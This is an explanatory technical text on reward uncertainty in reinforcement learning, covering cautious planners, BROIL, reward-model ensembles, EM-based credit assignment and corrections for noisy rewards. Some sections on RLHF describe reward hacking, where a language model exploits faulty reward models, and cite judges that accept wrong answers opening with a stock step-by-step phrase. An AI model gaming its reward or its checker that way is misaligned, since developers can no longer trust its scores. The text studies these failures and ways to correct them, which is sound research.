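The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while lava made up 5% of the test maps. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared how often a robot entered lava under their cautious planner and under one that followed the written reward literally. When the robot had a separate feature for each kind of terrain, the cautious planner largely avoided lava and the literal one did not. A harder version replaced these features with 50 raw measurements, none of which directly indicated lava. The results were similar if the designer's reward was a linear function of the measurements. If a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, both planners entered lava more often. The literal planner did so because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for a target. The cautious planner had to infer the reward from behaviour planned on the classifier's labels,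 which are a nonlinear function of the measurements. This made it harder to find a linear reward that matched the behaviour and to estimate how uncertain that reward was.

The experiments don't include a planner that simply averages rewards over the inferred posterior, so they can't separate the effects of inference and caution. For lava with a symmetric prior, the calculation above suggests that caution explains the result. In another experiment, two sensors agree about every cell in training, but at test time some cells register as targets on only one sensor. Either sensor could be the one that matters, so the posterior should divide the weight between them. A cell that registers on only one sensor is then worth about half as much as a real target on average, so a planner using the posterior mean would also tend to prefer the real target.

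Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the cautious planner avoids unfamiliar good things as well as unfamiliar bad ones, and would drive around a pot of gold. They suggest that the robot should use its uncertainty to decide when to ask the designer.

The problem in the lava example may also lie in the prior rather than the mean. A symmetric prior implies that unfamiliar terrain is as likely to help the robot as to harm it by the same amount, which few robot designers believe. Suppose the prior instead gave unfamiliar terrain a 10% chance of reducing the reward by 100 per cell and otherwise no effect. The mean would be −10 per cell and the shortcut would lose 16 on average, so a planner using the posterior mean would go around. The worst-case rule is therefore partly making up for a prior that left out the danger of unfamiliar terrain.

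### Mixing the average with the worst cases

Planning for the worst case ignores how likely it is, and the mean treats a small chance of disaster like any other cost. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, combine the two approaches in a method called BROIL. It chooses the policy that maximises

λ × E[X] + (1 − λ) × CVaR(X),

where X is the policy's expected return under a reward drawn from the posterior, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the user sets. CVaR stands for conditional value at risk, the average of X over its worst cases. A second number, α, determines how many cases count, so α = 0.95 means the worst 5%. With λ = 1, BROIL plans with the posterior mean. With λ = 0, only the worst cases matter.

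Suppose the roughness z of the mountain road has a standard deviation of 0.5. The road then costs 1.13 per trip on average, slightly less than the detour's 1.2. In the worst 5% of cases it costs at least 2.28, and the average over those cases is 2.86. As a reward, the road's conditional value at risk is therefore −2.86. Its value at risk is −2.28, the same kind of measure as the fifth percentile in the Atari table. Making the very worst costs ten times higher would change the conditional value at risk but not the value at risk. The detour always costs 1.2, so its conditional value at risk is −1.2. BROIL would choose the road only if λ were above 0.96.

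Conditional value at risk is also easier to optimise than a percentile. It is the maximum, over all thresholds t, of t − E[max(t − X, 0)] / (1 − α), where the expectation is the average shortfall of X below t. With a finite sample of rewards, the problem becomes a linear programme in the expected visits to each state and action, which standard software can solve quickly.

Under BROIL, the best policy may be random, although randomizing never helps a planner that uses only the mean. Suppose one route is worth 10 under the first of two possible rewards and 0 under the second, and a second route has these values reversed. Each route alone has a worst case of 0, but choosing between them by coin toss is worth 5 on average under either reward. BROIL treats the coin toss as safe because it measures risk using the policy's expected return under each reward, which already averages over the coin,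 even though a single trip will still earn either 10 or 0.

The main experiment uses a machine with four stages of wear. At each stage, the operator can replace parts or do nothing. The cost of doing nothing is uncertain, with a low average but a long tail of high costs that grows as the machine ages. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 rewards from the prior and set α to 0.99. The policy for the mean reward never replaces parts. With λ = 0, the policy sometimes replaces them at the second and third stages and always does at the fourth. They found that intermediate values of λ greatly improved the worst cases while lowering the average return only a little.

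The size of that improvement is uncertain because the worst 1% of 2,000 samples is only 20 rewards. BROIL also uses the same samples to choose the policy and to measure that policy's tail, so the optimizer's curse makes the tail look better than it is.

In the second experiment, a single demonstration doesn't show how bad it is to enter red cells. The policy for the mean reward takes a shortcut through them. A version of BROIL that measures returns relative to the demonstrator's avoids red completely when λ = 0, because the demonstrator never entered it. If BROIL uses the returns themselves, it crosses one red cell even at λ = 0, because white cells might also be bad to enter and a longer path crosses more of them. As with the lava, which policy counts as cautious depends on whether returns are measured relative to the demonstrator's.

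Brown and colleagues report that BROIL beats two earlier methods on average return and worst cases. They measure both over the sampled rewards, which BROIL optimises directly, so the comparison is weak evidence of performance under a true reward. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) later extends the approach to continuous states and unknown transitions.

### Several reward models for a language model

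Developers of language models also learn rewards from comparisons. People choose the better of two answers, and the developers fit a reward model, a network that scores answers, to those choices. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. If the training goes on too long, the scores may keep rising while the answers get worse.

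One precaution is to train several reward models and treat them as a rough sample from a posterior. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes three ways of combining their scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose four models all give one answer a score of 5, while another answer gets 20 from one model and 2 from each of the others. The second answer has the higher average, 6.5, but the first wins on lowest score, 5 to 2. Subtracting even 0.03 times the variance from the average also puts the first answer ahead, because the second answer's variance is about 61. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) explains that the variance penalty is meant to stop the language model from exploiting one faulty reward model.

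Scale is again a problem. If every score were ten times larger, the averages would be ten times larger but the variances a hundred times larger, so the developers would have to divide the multiplier by ten to keep the same trade-off. Comparisons also leave undetermined a constant that can be added to all of a model's scores for a question. If this constant differs between models, it affects the lowest score and the variance, whereas it shifts the average by the same amount for every answer to that question.

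If the reward models were a sample from the correct posterior, their average would still be the right reward for maximising expected quality. The penalty for changing the language model's behaviour does not depend on the reward, so the linearity argument still applies. A variance penalty needs another justification, either risk aversion or a suspicion that the reward models share errors that their disagreement doesn't reveal.

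There is some evidence for such shared errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites Gleave and Irving (2022), who found that disagreement between language reward models was only weakly related to their errors. They attributed this partly to the models all starting from the same language model. If five models have errors with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, their average has an error variance of 0.84. The expected variance among their scores is only 0.16, which makes the average look far more reliable than it is.

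The Atari experiments compare T-REX, an earlier method that fits a single reward network to the rankings, with an ensemble of five such networks. The ensemble raised the score from 3,336 to 5,925 in Beam Rider, from 221 to 254 in Breakout and from 1,033 to 1,165 in Space Invaders. But the score fell from 587 to 282 in Enduro and from 747 to 0 in Seaquest. The single-network scores come from an earlier paper, and Brown and colleagues don't explain how they combined the five networks for training, so the number of networks may not be the only reason the scores differ.

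Experiments with language models often use a larger reward model, called the gold model, in place of human judges. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) does this for 1,000 prompts. For each prompt, a language model writes up to 405 answers and a smaller reward model selects the one it scores highest. Of the three reward models compared, the standard one gave its selected answers the highest scores, but those answers got the lowest scores from the gold model. The answers selected by a Bayesian reward model got the highest gold-model scores. That model also has a non-negativity constraint, so its advantage can't be attributed to averaging alone.

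*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) provides clearer evidence for a penalty. Its reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer, and the experiment tries different quantiles of that range as the reward. Lower quantiles led to better scores from a 13-billion-parameter gold model on 500 test prompts. All the quantiles came from the same reward model, so the improvement came from penalising uncertainty, not from averaging several models. Picking the best of several answers was also a milder test of a reward model than training on it. Two alternative reward models did about as well as a standard one at picking answers, but gold scores quickly fell when PPO trained a language model on the alternatives.

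## Crediting a reward to the most probable situation

An agent may know exactly what reward it received but not which situation produced it. This is the reverse of the robot's problem with lava, where the robot knows what it has driven onto but not what that is worth. Suppose a shopper buys melons of two varieties, honey and field, which are equally common and look the same. Honey melons are always sweet, worth 1 to her, and field melons are always bland, worth 0. The shop's labels are right 80% of the time. She tastes every melon and wants to learn the value of each variety. *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias*, a review of human learning, describes a similar mix-up between two pastries as a credit-assignment problem.

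*Posterior Weighted Reinforcement Learning with State Uncertainty* (Larsen, Leslie and colleagues, 2010) studies this problem in a simple setting. On each trial, the world is in one of several states, independently of earlier trials, and the learner receives a random reward whose mean depends on the state. The learner observes the reward correctly (misreported rewards need a different correction) but has only a cue to the state. The cue is right with probability ρ, which the learner knows.

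If the learner could see the state, it could keep an estimate Q for each state and update it in small steps, as in Q-learning but with the reward R alone as the target. Each estimate would settle around its state's mean reward. A planner could then use these estimates as the rewards in the Bellman equation.

### Assigning rewards by the cue alone

The simplest rule is a hard assignment, which credits the whole reward to the state that the cue indicates. Larsen and colleagues call it "winner takes all". Melons labelled honey are sweet 80% of the time, so the shopper's value for honey melons settles at 0.8. Her value for field melons settles at 0.2. More melons or a lower learning rate would make these estimates steadier but no more accurate.

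The second rule, a soft assignment, divides the credit by updating every state and multiplying each step by the probability of that state given the cue. When a sweet melon is presented, the honey estimate gets a weight of 0.8 if the label is right and 0.2 if it is wrong. Its average weight is therefore 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 for sweet melons, and it is 0.32 for bland ones. The two kinds are equally common, so the honey value settles at 0.68 and the field value at 0.32.

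This is worse than ignoring the uncertainty, because label errors now count twice. Some sweet melons are mislabeled, and even when a sweet melon's label is right, part of the credit goes to field melons.

Larsen and colleagues simulated two states whose rewards were normally distributed with means of 6 and 2 and a variance of 1. After 2,000 trials, the estimates agreed well with the formulas. For a cue that is right 80% of the time, the formulas give 5.2 and 2.8 under the winner-takes-all rule, and 4.72 and 3.28 under the soft rule.

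### Using the reward as evidence

Both rules ignore what the reward reveals about the state. Once the shopper suspects that honey melons are sweeter, a sweet melon with a field label should look to her like a possible labelling error. Larsen and colleagues' third rule, posterior weighted reinforcement learning, takes this into account by giving state i the weight

ρ(i) × f(R; i, Q(i)) / (sum of the same product over all states),

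where ρ(i) is the probability of state i given the cue, and f(R; i, Q(i)) is the probability (or density) of the reward if state i has mean Q(i). This is Bayes' rule with the current estimates in place of the true means.

Suppose the shopper's values are 0.68 for honey and 0.32 for field, and she treats each as the chance that a melon of that variety is sweet. For a sweet melon labelled field, the products are 0.2 × 0.68 = 0.136 for honey and 0.8 × 0.32 = 0.256 for field, so the probability that it is a honey melon rises from 20% to 35%. For a sweet melon labelled honey, that probability rises from 80% to 89%. Averaged over all sweet melons, the honey weight rises from 0.68 to 0.785.

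If she keeps a long record of labels and tastes and goes through it repeatedly, starting from equal values, the honey value is 0.68 after the first pass, 0.785 after the second and 0.844 after the third. The first pass gives the same result as the soft rule because equal values make the taste uninformative. The honey value reaches 0.95 after ten passes and 0.995 after a hundred, while the field value falls towards 0. Convergence is slow because the true values are at the ends of the possible range.

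### Expectation-maximisation

The repeated passes are an example of expectation-maximisation, or EM, a standard method for estimating quantities when part of the data is missing. Here the missing part is the variety of each melon. The steps are:

1. Choose a starting value for each variety.
2. For each melon in the record, calculate the probability of each variety from the label, the taste and the current values.
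3. Set each variety's value to the average taste of all the melons, weighted by these probabilities.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values stop changing.

Step 2 is the expectation step and step 3 is the maximisation step. Each round leaves the recorded data at least as probable under the model as before, so the procedure moves towards a local maximum of the likelihood.

Larsen and colleagues' rule takes a small step after each reward instead of going through a whole record. They show that it closely matches Titterington's (1984) online version of EM, except that Titterington's version also divides each step by the probability of the state given the cue. Without this division, a step can't push an estimated chance of reward below 0 or above 1.

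Their convergence argument begins with a learner whose values are already correct. Its weights are then correct too, so it credits each state with the share of rewards of each size that the state actually produces. The average reward credited to each state is therefore its true mean, so the expected change in every estimate is zero.

That doesn't prove that a learner with wrong values will reach the right ones. To study this, Larsen and colleagues use the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predicted distribution of rewards is from the real one. They show that the expected step never points towards a higher divergence. If the learning rate falls at a suitable pace, the estimates therefore converge to a point where the divergence is flat, which may be only a local minimum.

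In the simulations, posterior weighting recovered the means of 6 and 2 for most cue reliabilities. It also worked when the rewards were 0 or 1 and the probability of a 1 was 0.8 in one state and 0.2 in the other. When the rewards were normally distributed and the cue was not much better than chance, the two estimates were sometimes swapped.

Even after seeing the reward, the learner has to split credit between the possible states according to their probabilities. Suppose two states have normal rewards with means of 2 and 3 and a variance of 1, and the cue is right 80% of the time. A learner who gives all the credit for each reward to the state that is most probable after seeing it would settle on estimates of about 1.89 and 3.11. It would often credit unusually low rewards from the better state to the worse one, and unusually high rewards from the worse state to the better one, which exaggerates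 the difference between them.

### A wrong model or a bad start

Posterior weighting needs the reliability of the cue, a reasonable starting point, and a model of how rewards vary within each state. The table shows the values EM reaches for the shopper under different assumptions, when the true values are 1 and 0.

| Assumed rewards | Assumed label accuracy | Starting values | Honey | Field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
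| Sweet or bland (correct) | 80% (correct) | equal | 1 | 0 |
| Sweet or bland | 90% | equal | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| Normal, variance 1 | 80% | equal | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| Normal, variance 0.1 | 80% | equal | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Normal, variance 0.1 | 80% | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

The second row shows the effect of trusting the labels too much. If the shopper didn't know how accurate the labels were, they couldn't find the right values, because perfect labels with values of 0.8 and 0.2 predict the same data as 80% accurate labels with values of 1 and 0.

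In the third row, the shopper assumes that taste varies so widely within a variety that sweetness is only weak evidence of a melon's variety. Her values are worse than those from winner takes all. Larsen and colleagues describe their rule as robust to a wrong model because it makes the predicted distribution of rewards as close to the real one as the model allows. But a planner needs accurate means, and a close fit to the distribution doesn't guarantee them.

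In the last row, the shopper starts with the mistaken belief that field melons are the sweet ones. Under her narrow model, a sweet melon fits the field variety so much better than the other that the label hardly affects her conclusion. She therefore credits most sweet melons to the field variety, which reinforces her mistake.

Larsen and colleagues find the same trap in their example with means of 2 and 6, where the swapped values are a local minimum of the divergence. This minimum disappears when the cue is right 99% of the time, but at 60% it is almost as low as the minimum at the correct values. With the correct sweet-or-bland model, the shopper's likelihood has only one peak, because its logarithm is concave in the two values.

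*Benefits of over-parameterization with EM* (Xu, Hsu and Maleki, 2018) proves that EM can fall into such traps even with unlimited data and a correct model. The data come from two normal distributions with means θ and −θ, in known proportions. If one proportion is slightly above half and EM starts with the wrong sign for θ, it settles on a wrong value. This start links the larger proportion to the wrong distribution, so EM attributes too much of the data to that distribution. For θ = 1, this happens when the larger proportion is below about 0.77.

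They fix this by treating the proportions as unknown and estimating them too. EM then reaches the correct solution from almost any starting point, though the names of the distributions may be swapped. A similar approach might help Larsen's learner when rewards are normally distributed. If it ended with swapped values and an estimated cue accuracy of 20%, it could use the knowledge that the cue is usually right to swap the values back. The approach wouldn't help the shopper, who can't estimate the labels' accuracy from the data.

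False solutions are harder to avoid with more than two distributions. *Global Convergence of Gradient EM for Over-Parameterized Gaussian Mixtures* (2025) shows a run in which one estimated mean gets stuck between two true ones, and finds that fitting more distributions than the data contain makes success more likely. But according to *Local linear convergence of gradient methods for overparameterized Gaussian mixtures* (2026), the extra distributions slow the standard methods near the answer.

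### When the rewards change places

A learner can also fall into the trap after learning the right values. Larsen and colleagues swapped the means of 2 and 6 after 500 trials, with a cue that was right 80% of the time. Under the two rules that ignore the reward when setting the weights, the estimates moved towards the new means but remained biased. Under posterior weighting with normal rewards, they stayed at the old values.

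They explain the failure with a single trial. The old values are 2 for state 1 and 6 for state 2. After the exchange, the cue gives state 1 a probability of 0.9, and the reward is 6, the new mean for that state. But a reward of 6 is about 3,000 times as likely under the old value for state 2 as under the old value for state 1, so the probability of state 1 falls to 0.003. The learner gives almost all the credit to state 2, whose value is already 6, so its estimates barely change.

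Estimating the variance of the rewards as well as their means helped with both the exchange and early mistakes. When the initial variance estimates are large, the learner relies less on the reward and more on the cue. The learner still failed to adapt to the exchange when the cue was unreliable. Larsen and colleagues also suggest testing for a change and restarting the estimation when the cue and the rewards disagree too often.

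Their learner did adapt when rewards were 0 or 1. But Ez-zizi, Farrell and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement learning under uncertainty*, point out that it can get stuck if the rewards are certain and it has learned them exactly. If the shopper valued honey melons at exactly 1 and field melons at exactly 0, and the two varieties then swapped tastes, she would consider a bland honey melon impossible. She would therefore conclude that every bland melon was a field melon, whatever its label, and never revise her values.

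### Soft weights with a shared error

Soft weights fail in the second rule because it computes a separate average for each state with weights that leave out the reward. Such averages are biased unless the weights use all the relevant evidence. *Partial Observability*, a set of lecture slides by Sutton and Barto, describes both this rule, called replicated Q-learning, and another way to use weights based on the cue alone, called linear Q-learning. Linear Q-learning compares the reward with a single prediction, the average of the state values weighted by their probabilities, and uses the error to update the value of every state.

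For the shopper, values of 1 and 0 predict 0.8 for a melon labelled honey. The error is +0.2 in 80% of cases and −0.8 in the other 20%, so it averages zero. The errors also average zero for a melon labelled field, so the values stay at 1 and 0. No other pair of values has this property, so there is no second solution with the values swapped. The method is a form of linear regression. It requires knowing how reliable the labels are, but not how the rewards vary within each state.

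The shared-error rule uses the data less efficiently. With means of 2 and 6 and a cue that is right 80% of the time, the reward usually reveals the state almost with certainty, but the rule doesn't use that information. Over a long record, its estimates would have more than twice the standard error of those from posterior weighting with the correct model and good starting values.

### Acting on the values

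The shopper's value of 0.8 is biased as an estimate for honey melons, but it is the correct average for melons labelled honey. If she chooses only by the same labels, she doesn't need the values of the varieties. Larsen and colleagues note that much research on hidden states takes this approach, attaching rewards to the agent's beliefs instead of the states themselves.

The difference between the true and biased values matters when the shopper combines them with new probabilities. *Reinforcement Learning for Problems with Hidden State* (Hasinoff, 2003) reviews two shortcuts for acting when the state is uncertain. One acts as if the most probable state were true, and the other weights each state's value by its probability. With the true values of 1 and 0, a melon labelled honey is worth 1 by the first method, which is too high, and 0.8 by the second, which is right. With the biased values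 of 0.8 and 0.2, the second method gives 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. This allows for the labelling errors twice, so the shopper would wrongly prefer a peach worth a sure 0.75.

If another shop's labels were right 95% of the time, its honey-labelled melons would be worth 0.95. Using the biased values, the shopper would estimate their worth at 0.8 by the first method and 0.77 by the second, and would wrongly prefer a sure 0.9 in both cases.

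Ez-zizi and colleagues note that winner takes all can be good enough when only the ranking matters. In their experiment, participants saw patches of black and white dots, either mostly light or mostly dark, and had to learn which of two shapes to click for each kind of patch. After 100 trials, the correct shapes swapped without warning. Winner takes all best described the choices of 14 of the 31 participants and posterior weighting those of 7, while the results for the other 10 were inconclusive. Posterior weighting mainly described people who adapted slowly or not at all. Participants had little reason to learn accurate values, since choosing the better shape earned the same reward however far apart their estimates were. Larsen and colleagues had proposed the more direct test of asking people what average reward they associate with each state.

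## Rewards seen through a faulty signal: corrections that restore the right average

The melon shopper always observed the reward correctly but could not be sure which variety had produced it. In other problems, the agent knows what it did but may receive the wrong reward. For example, a cleaning robot should earn 1 when it removes a stain and 0 when it doesn't, but its reward comes from a dirt sensor that is wrong 20% of the time.

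Averaging many readings does not remove this error. If scrubbing always works, the sensor reports a 1 only 80% of the time, and if scrubbing never works, it still does so 20% of the time. Good actions therefore look worse than they are, and bad actions look better. Wang, Liu and Li (2018) show in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, published at the AAAI conference in 2020, how a learner that knows the error rates can correct this bias.

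### Inverting the confusion matrix

A confusion matrix has a row for each true reward and a column for each reported one. Each entry is the probability of that report given that true reward. For the dirt sensor it is:

| True reward | Report of 0 | Report of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Wang and colleagues replace each report with a surrogate reward, choosing the surrogates so that they average out to the true reward. If x stands for a report of 1 and y for a report of 0, each row of the matrix gives one equation:

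- true reward 1: 0.8x + 0.2y = 1;
- true reward 0: 0.2x + 0.8y = 0.

The solution is x = 1.33 and y = −0.33. Because the equations set the average surrogate equal to the true reward in both cases, the surrogate is sampling-unbiased.

The same argument covers any number of reward levels. If C is the confusion matrix and R is the list of true levels, the surrogates must satisfy C × (surrogates) = R, so they are C⁻¹R. For rewards of 0 and 1 this simplifies to

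surrogate = (report − a) / (1 − a − b),

where a is the false positive rate, the probability that a true 0 produces a report of 1, and b is the false negative rate, the probability that a true 1 produces a report of 0. The formula breaks down when a + b = 1, because the report then has the same distribution whatever the truth is.

With three or more reward levels, the correction can change which action looks best even if the same error matrix applies everywhere. Suppose one action always earns 3 and another always earns 5, and the sensor reports a true 5 as 0 half the time and makes no other errors. The second action's reports average 2.5, so it looks worse than the first. Inverting the matrix turns a report of 5 into a surrogate of 10 and leaves other reports unchanged. This restores the second action's average to 5.

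For continuous rewards, Wang and colleagues divide the range into intervals and treat each interval as a level. Narrower intervals are more accurate but give the matrix more entries to estimate. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) also uses intervals but lets the reported rewards stay continuous.

### Three repairs for one sensor

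Suppose the robot removes the stain in 10% of its attempts across all methods. Bayes' rule then gives a 31% chance that the stain is gone after a report of 1 (0.08/0.26) and a 3% chance after a report of 0 (0.02/0.74). The most probable true reward is 0 in both cases, so a robot that fills in this value gives every action the same reward and learns nothing.

The posterior mean reward is 0.31 after a report of 1 and 0.03 after a report of 0. The table compares the posterior mean with the other options for three actions that differ in how often they work.

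| Reward used for learning | After a report of 1 | After a report of 0 | Works 10% of the time | Works 50% | Works 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw report | 1 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Most probable reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Posterior mean, all attempts pooled | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Inverted surrogate | 1.33 | −0.33 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

If scrubbing works half the time, its pooled posterior mean is only 0.17 per attempt. The prior of 10% describes the robot's typical attempt, and scrubbing works much more often than that. The same shrinkage towards the prior removed the optimizer's curse, but here the prior describes the wrong group of cases.

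Ranking the three actions by either the raw reports or the pooled posterior mean gives the correct order, because the averages of both rise in a straight line with the true average. They go wrong when the robot compares an action with a reward it knows exactly. Using the pooled posterior mean, it would choose a sure 0.3 over scrubbing and lose 0.2 per attempt. Using the raw reports, it would prefer the weakest action, worth 0.1, to a sure 0.2. The same error can arise when a robot chooses when to stop, as with the van that should have stayed in the garage.

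The figure of 0.31 is still the best forecast for someone who sees a report of 1 without knowing which method the robot used.

### Which averages the Bellman equation accepts

The Bellman equation uses only the average reward for each state s and action a. A substitute T for the true reward r therefore gives the right values if

E[T | s, a] = E[r | s, a] for every state and action.

A posterior mean meets this condition if it takes account of the state and action as well as the report. The rule of iterated expectation then gives

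E[ E[r | report, s, a] | s, a ] = E[r | s, a].

The inner average is the posterior mean, and the outer one averages it over the reports that this state and action produce. The pooled version leaves s and a out of the inner average. Its average over all attempts is still the correct 0.1, but its average for each action need not be correct.

The surrogate also meets the condition, because its average given the true reward is that reward, and therefore its average given the state and action is E[r | s, a]. This holds only if the error rates are the same for every state and action, or if a separate matrix is used wherever they differ.

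For scrubbing, the posterior mean that accounts for the action is 0.8 after a report of 1 and 0.2 after a report of 0, which averages 0.5. But to calculate it, the robot must already know that scrubbing works half the time, which is what it is trying to find out. Expectation-maximisation solves this problem, as it did for the melon shopper. If the robot starts with a prior of 10% for scrubbing and uses each average as the next prior, its estimates are 0.17, 0.25 and 0.32 after the first three rounds and 0.49 after the tenth. The surrogate needs no prior and gives 0.5 in one pass.

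### Q-learning with surrogates, and the price in variance

Replacing the true reward with the surrogate leaves Q-learning's average target unchanged, so the expected update is still zero at the correct values. Wang and colleagues prove that the table converges to these values in a finite problem if the learning rates fall at a suitable pace. As with true rewards, discounting shrinks the largest error in the table on average at each update. The surrogates are also bounded, so their extra noise averages out.

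Averaging out that noise takes more data. For scrubbing, the true reward has a variance of 0.25 and the surrogate's is 0.25/0.6² = 0.69, so the robot needs 2.8 times as many attempts for the same precision. For the action that works 10% of the time, it needs 5.9 times as many. With an error rate of 40%, the surrogates would be 3 and −2, and scrubbing would need 25 times as many attempts.

Wang and colleagues give an upper bound on the data that a version of Q-learning needs, which grows with 1/det(C)². For two reward levels, det(C) is 1 − a − b, so the factor here is also 2.8. This factor compares worst-case bounds, and the factor for a particular action can be higher, as the 5.9 shows. The extra variance also worsens the optimizer's curse while data are limited, because Q-learning takes its maximum over noisier entries. One remedy Wang and colleagues suggest is a weighted average of the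 surrogate and the uncorrected reward, which reduces variance but adds some bias.

### Wrong or unknown error rates

Suppose the sensor errs 20% of the time but the robot believes it errs 30% of the time. The robot's surrogates for the three actions in the table then average −0.1, 0.5 and 1.1. They still rank the actions correctly, despite errors in their values.

The ranking of actions can change if their error rates differ. Suppose mopping works 40% of the time but leaves the floor wet, and the sensor reports a wet stain as a clean floor 40% of the time. Mopping then produces a report of 1 in 56% of cases. The surrogate designed for 20% errors gives mopping an estimated value of 0.6, above scrubbing's 0.5, although its true value is 0.4. The robot therefore ranks mopping above scrubbing, and more data would make it more certain of this wrong ranking.

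When the matrix is unknown, Wang and colleagues estimate it during learning:

1. Record the reports for each state and action.
2. Take the most common report as the true reward for that state and action.
3. Among all the states and actions with the same assumed true reward, count how often each report occurred. These shares form one row of the matrix.
4. Repeat the estimate as more reports arrive.

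The procedure works only if a given action in a given state always earns the same true reward. If the true reward can vary, a report of 1 in 80% of cases could mean that the action always succeeds and the sensor errs 20% of the time, or that the action succeeds 80% of the time and the sensor is perfect. The procedure therefore cannot handle scrubbing, which works half the time. It also requires the most common report to be the correct one.

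Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Everitt and colleagues (2017), whom Wang and colleagues cite, proved that any agent can go wrong if it assumes nothing about how its reward is corrupted.

### Results on a balancing task and video games

In CartPole, a standard test, the agent balances a pole on a cart and earns a reward of 1 for every step, up to 200. Wang and colleagues changed some of these rewards to −1. The table shows average scores for Q-learning and for DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network instead of a lookup table of values.

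| Error rate | Q-learning, raw reports | Known matrix | Estimated matrix | DQN, raw reports | Known matrix | Estimated matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 170.0 | 165.8 | 181.9 | 187.2 | 200.0 | 200.0 |
| 30% | 134.9 | 149.3 | 161.1 | 173.4 | 175.3 | 186.7 |
| 70% | 56.6 | 177.6 | 172.1 | 17.2 | 185.8 | 189.3 |

With error rates of 10% and 30%, the reported reward averages 0.8 and 0.4 per step. Both are positive, so keeping the pole up still maximizes the total reported reward. The smaller gaps in the first two rows must therefore come from the speed of learning or from chance. At 70%, the average is −0.4, so dropping the pole at once maximizes the total reported reward, which is consistent with DQN's 17 steps.

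The good scores with an estimated matrix at a 70% error rate are hard to reconcile with majority voting, because most reports of a true reward of 1 are then −1. From the reports alone, a learner cannot distinguish a true reward of 1 with 70% errors from a true reward of −1 with 30% errors. The learner must have had other information, perhaps that 1 was the only true reward.

In five Atari games with 30% errors, the estimated surrogate raised the total score by 80.8%. Carnival alone accounts for 70% of that gain, and the score in Seaquest fell from 409 to 262.

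### When the true outcome is measured only sometimes

A learner that can occasionally observe the true reward doesn't need a confusion matrix. In *The Surrogate Is Not the Reward*, Lee and Kosorok (2026) study contextual bandits, decision problems where an action affects the present reward but not later situations. For example, a phone app might send prompts to exercise. It can count steps for free, but measuring the health outcome it is meant to improve requires a clinic test, and the budget covers only some tests.

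Lee and Kosorok call the step count a surrogate, but they don't use it as the reward. The app uses it to predict the health outcome and to decide whether to pay for a test. It then learns from the quantity

Φ = h + (Q/ρ) × (Y − h),

where h is the predicted outcome, Y is the true outcome, ρ is the probability of testing, and Q is 1 if the app tests and 0 if it doesn't. Without a test, Φ is just the prediction. With a test, Φ adds the prediction error, or residual, divided by the probability of testing. With ρ = 0.25, each tested case also represents three similar untested ones, so its residual counts four times.

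Suppose the prediction is 0.6, the true outcome is 0.8 and ρ is 0.25. Φ is 0.6 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.4 if the app tests and 0.6 if it doesn't, which averages 0.25 × 1.4 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.8. A prediction of 0 would give the same average but raise the variance from 0.12 to 1.92. A bad prediction therefore increases the variance without causing bias, though a wrong confusion matrix does cause bias.

The proof uses iterated expectation twice. Given the context, action and step count, Q/ρ has mean 1, so the two h terms cancel and the mean of Φ is the expected outcome. Averaging over step counts then gives the expected outcome for that context and action, which is what the learner needs.

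The correction works only if the app has the value of ρ, and ρ is above zero wherever the outcome matters to the choice. Whether to test must also depend only on what the app has already recorded. If people who feel worse skip their tests, the outcome affects whether the app records it, and the correction fails.

Each case contributes its expected squared residual divided by ρ to the variance, with more weight if the case matters for choosing between policies. Lee and Kosorok therefore test more often when the candidate policies disagree and when the outcome is hard to predict from the step count. In their simulations, ignoring either factor led to worse decisions.

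They also show the value of waiting for the free measurement before deciding whether to test. In their example, one of two actions is better, and the free measurement reveals only whether the true outcome would show which. If the true outcome is informative in 5% of rounds and the budget allows 10 tests in 10,000 rounds, then by their bound a learner that must decide before seeing the free measurement loses at least 125 in the less favourable case, because its tests may all fall in uninformative rounds. A learner that waits needs only one test and loses about 0.5 on average.

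### Automatic checkers for language models

Developers train language models on mathematics and programming by rewarding the answers that an automatic checker accepts. The checker may compare a final answer with a stored one, run a program against tests, or use another language model as a judge. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), developers often treat the checker's verdict as exact.

The reward signal is often wrong. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, cite tests in which language-model judges accepted 35% to 67% of wrong answers that opened with a stock phrase about solving the problem step by step. They also cite a finding that 38% of the answers rejected by a rule-based checker were correct. The false negative rate is a different measure, the share of correct answers that the checker rejects.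 It would be 28% if the checker rejected half of all answers and accepted no wrong ones.

Cai and colleagues propose a "backward" correction that uses the same surrogate as Wang and colleagues. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) do the same in *Noise-corrected GRPO*. But the correction has no effect in GRPO, a widely used training algorithm. GRPO has the model write several answers to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. These steps undo the correction, which only shifts and stretches the rewards. For example, if the checker accepts one answer out of four, that answer scores 1.73 and the others score −0.58, whether the rewards are the original 1 and 0 or the corrected 1.33 and −0.33.

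Both groups recognise this and change the algorithm. Cai and colleagues drop the division by the group's standard deviation. El Mansouri and colleagues either divide by an estimate of what the standard deviation would be with true rewards, or use Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits the division.

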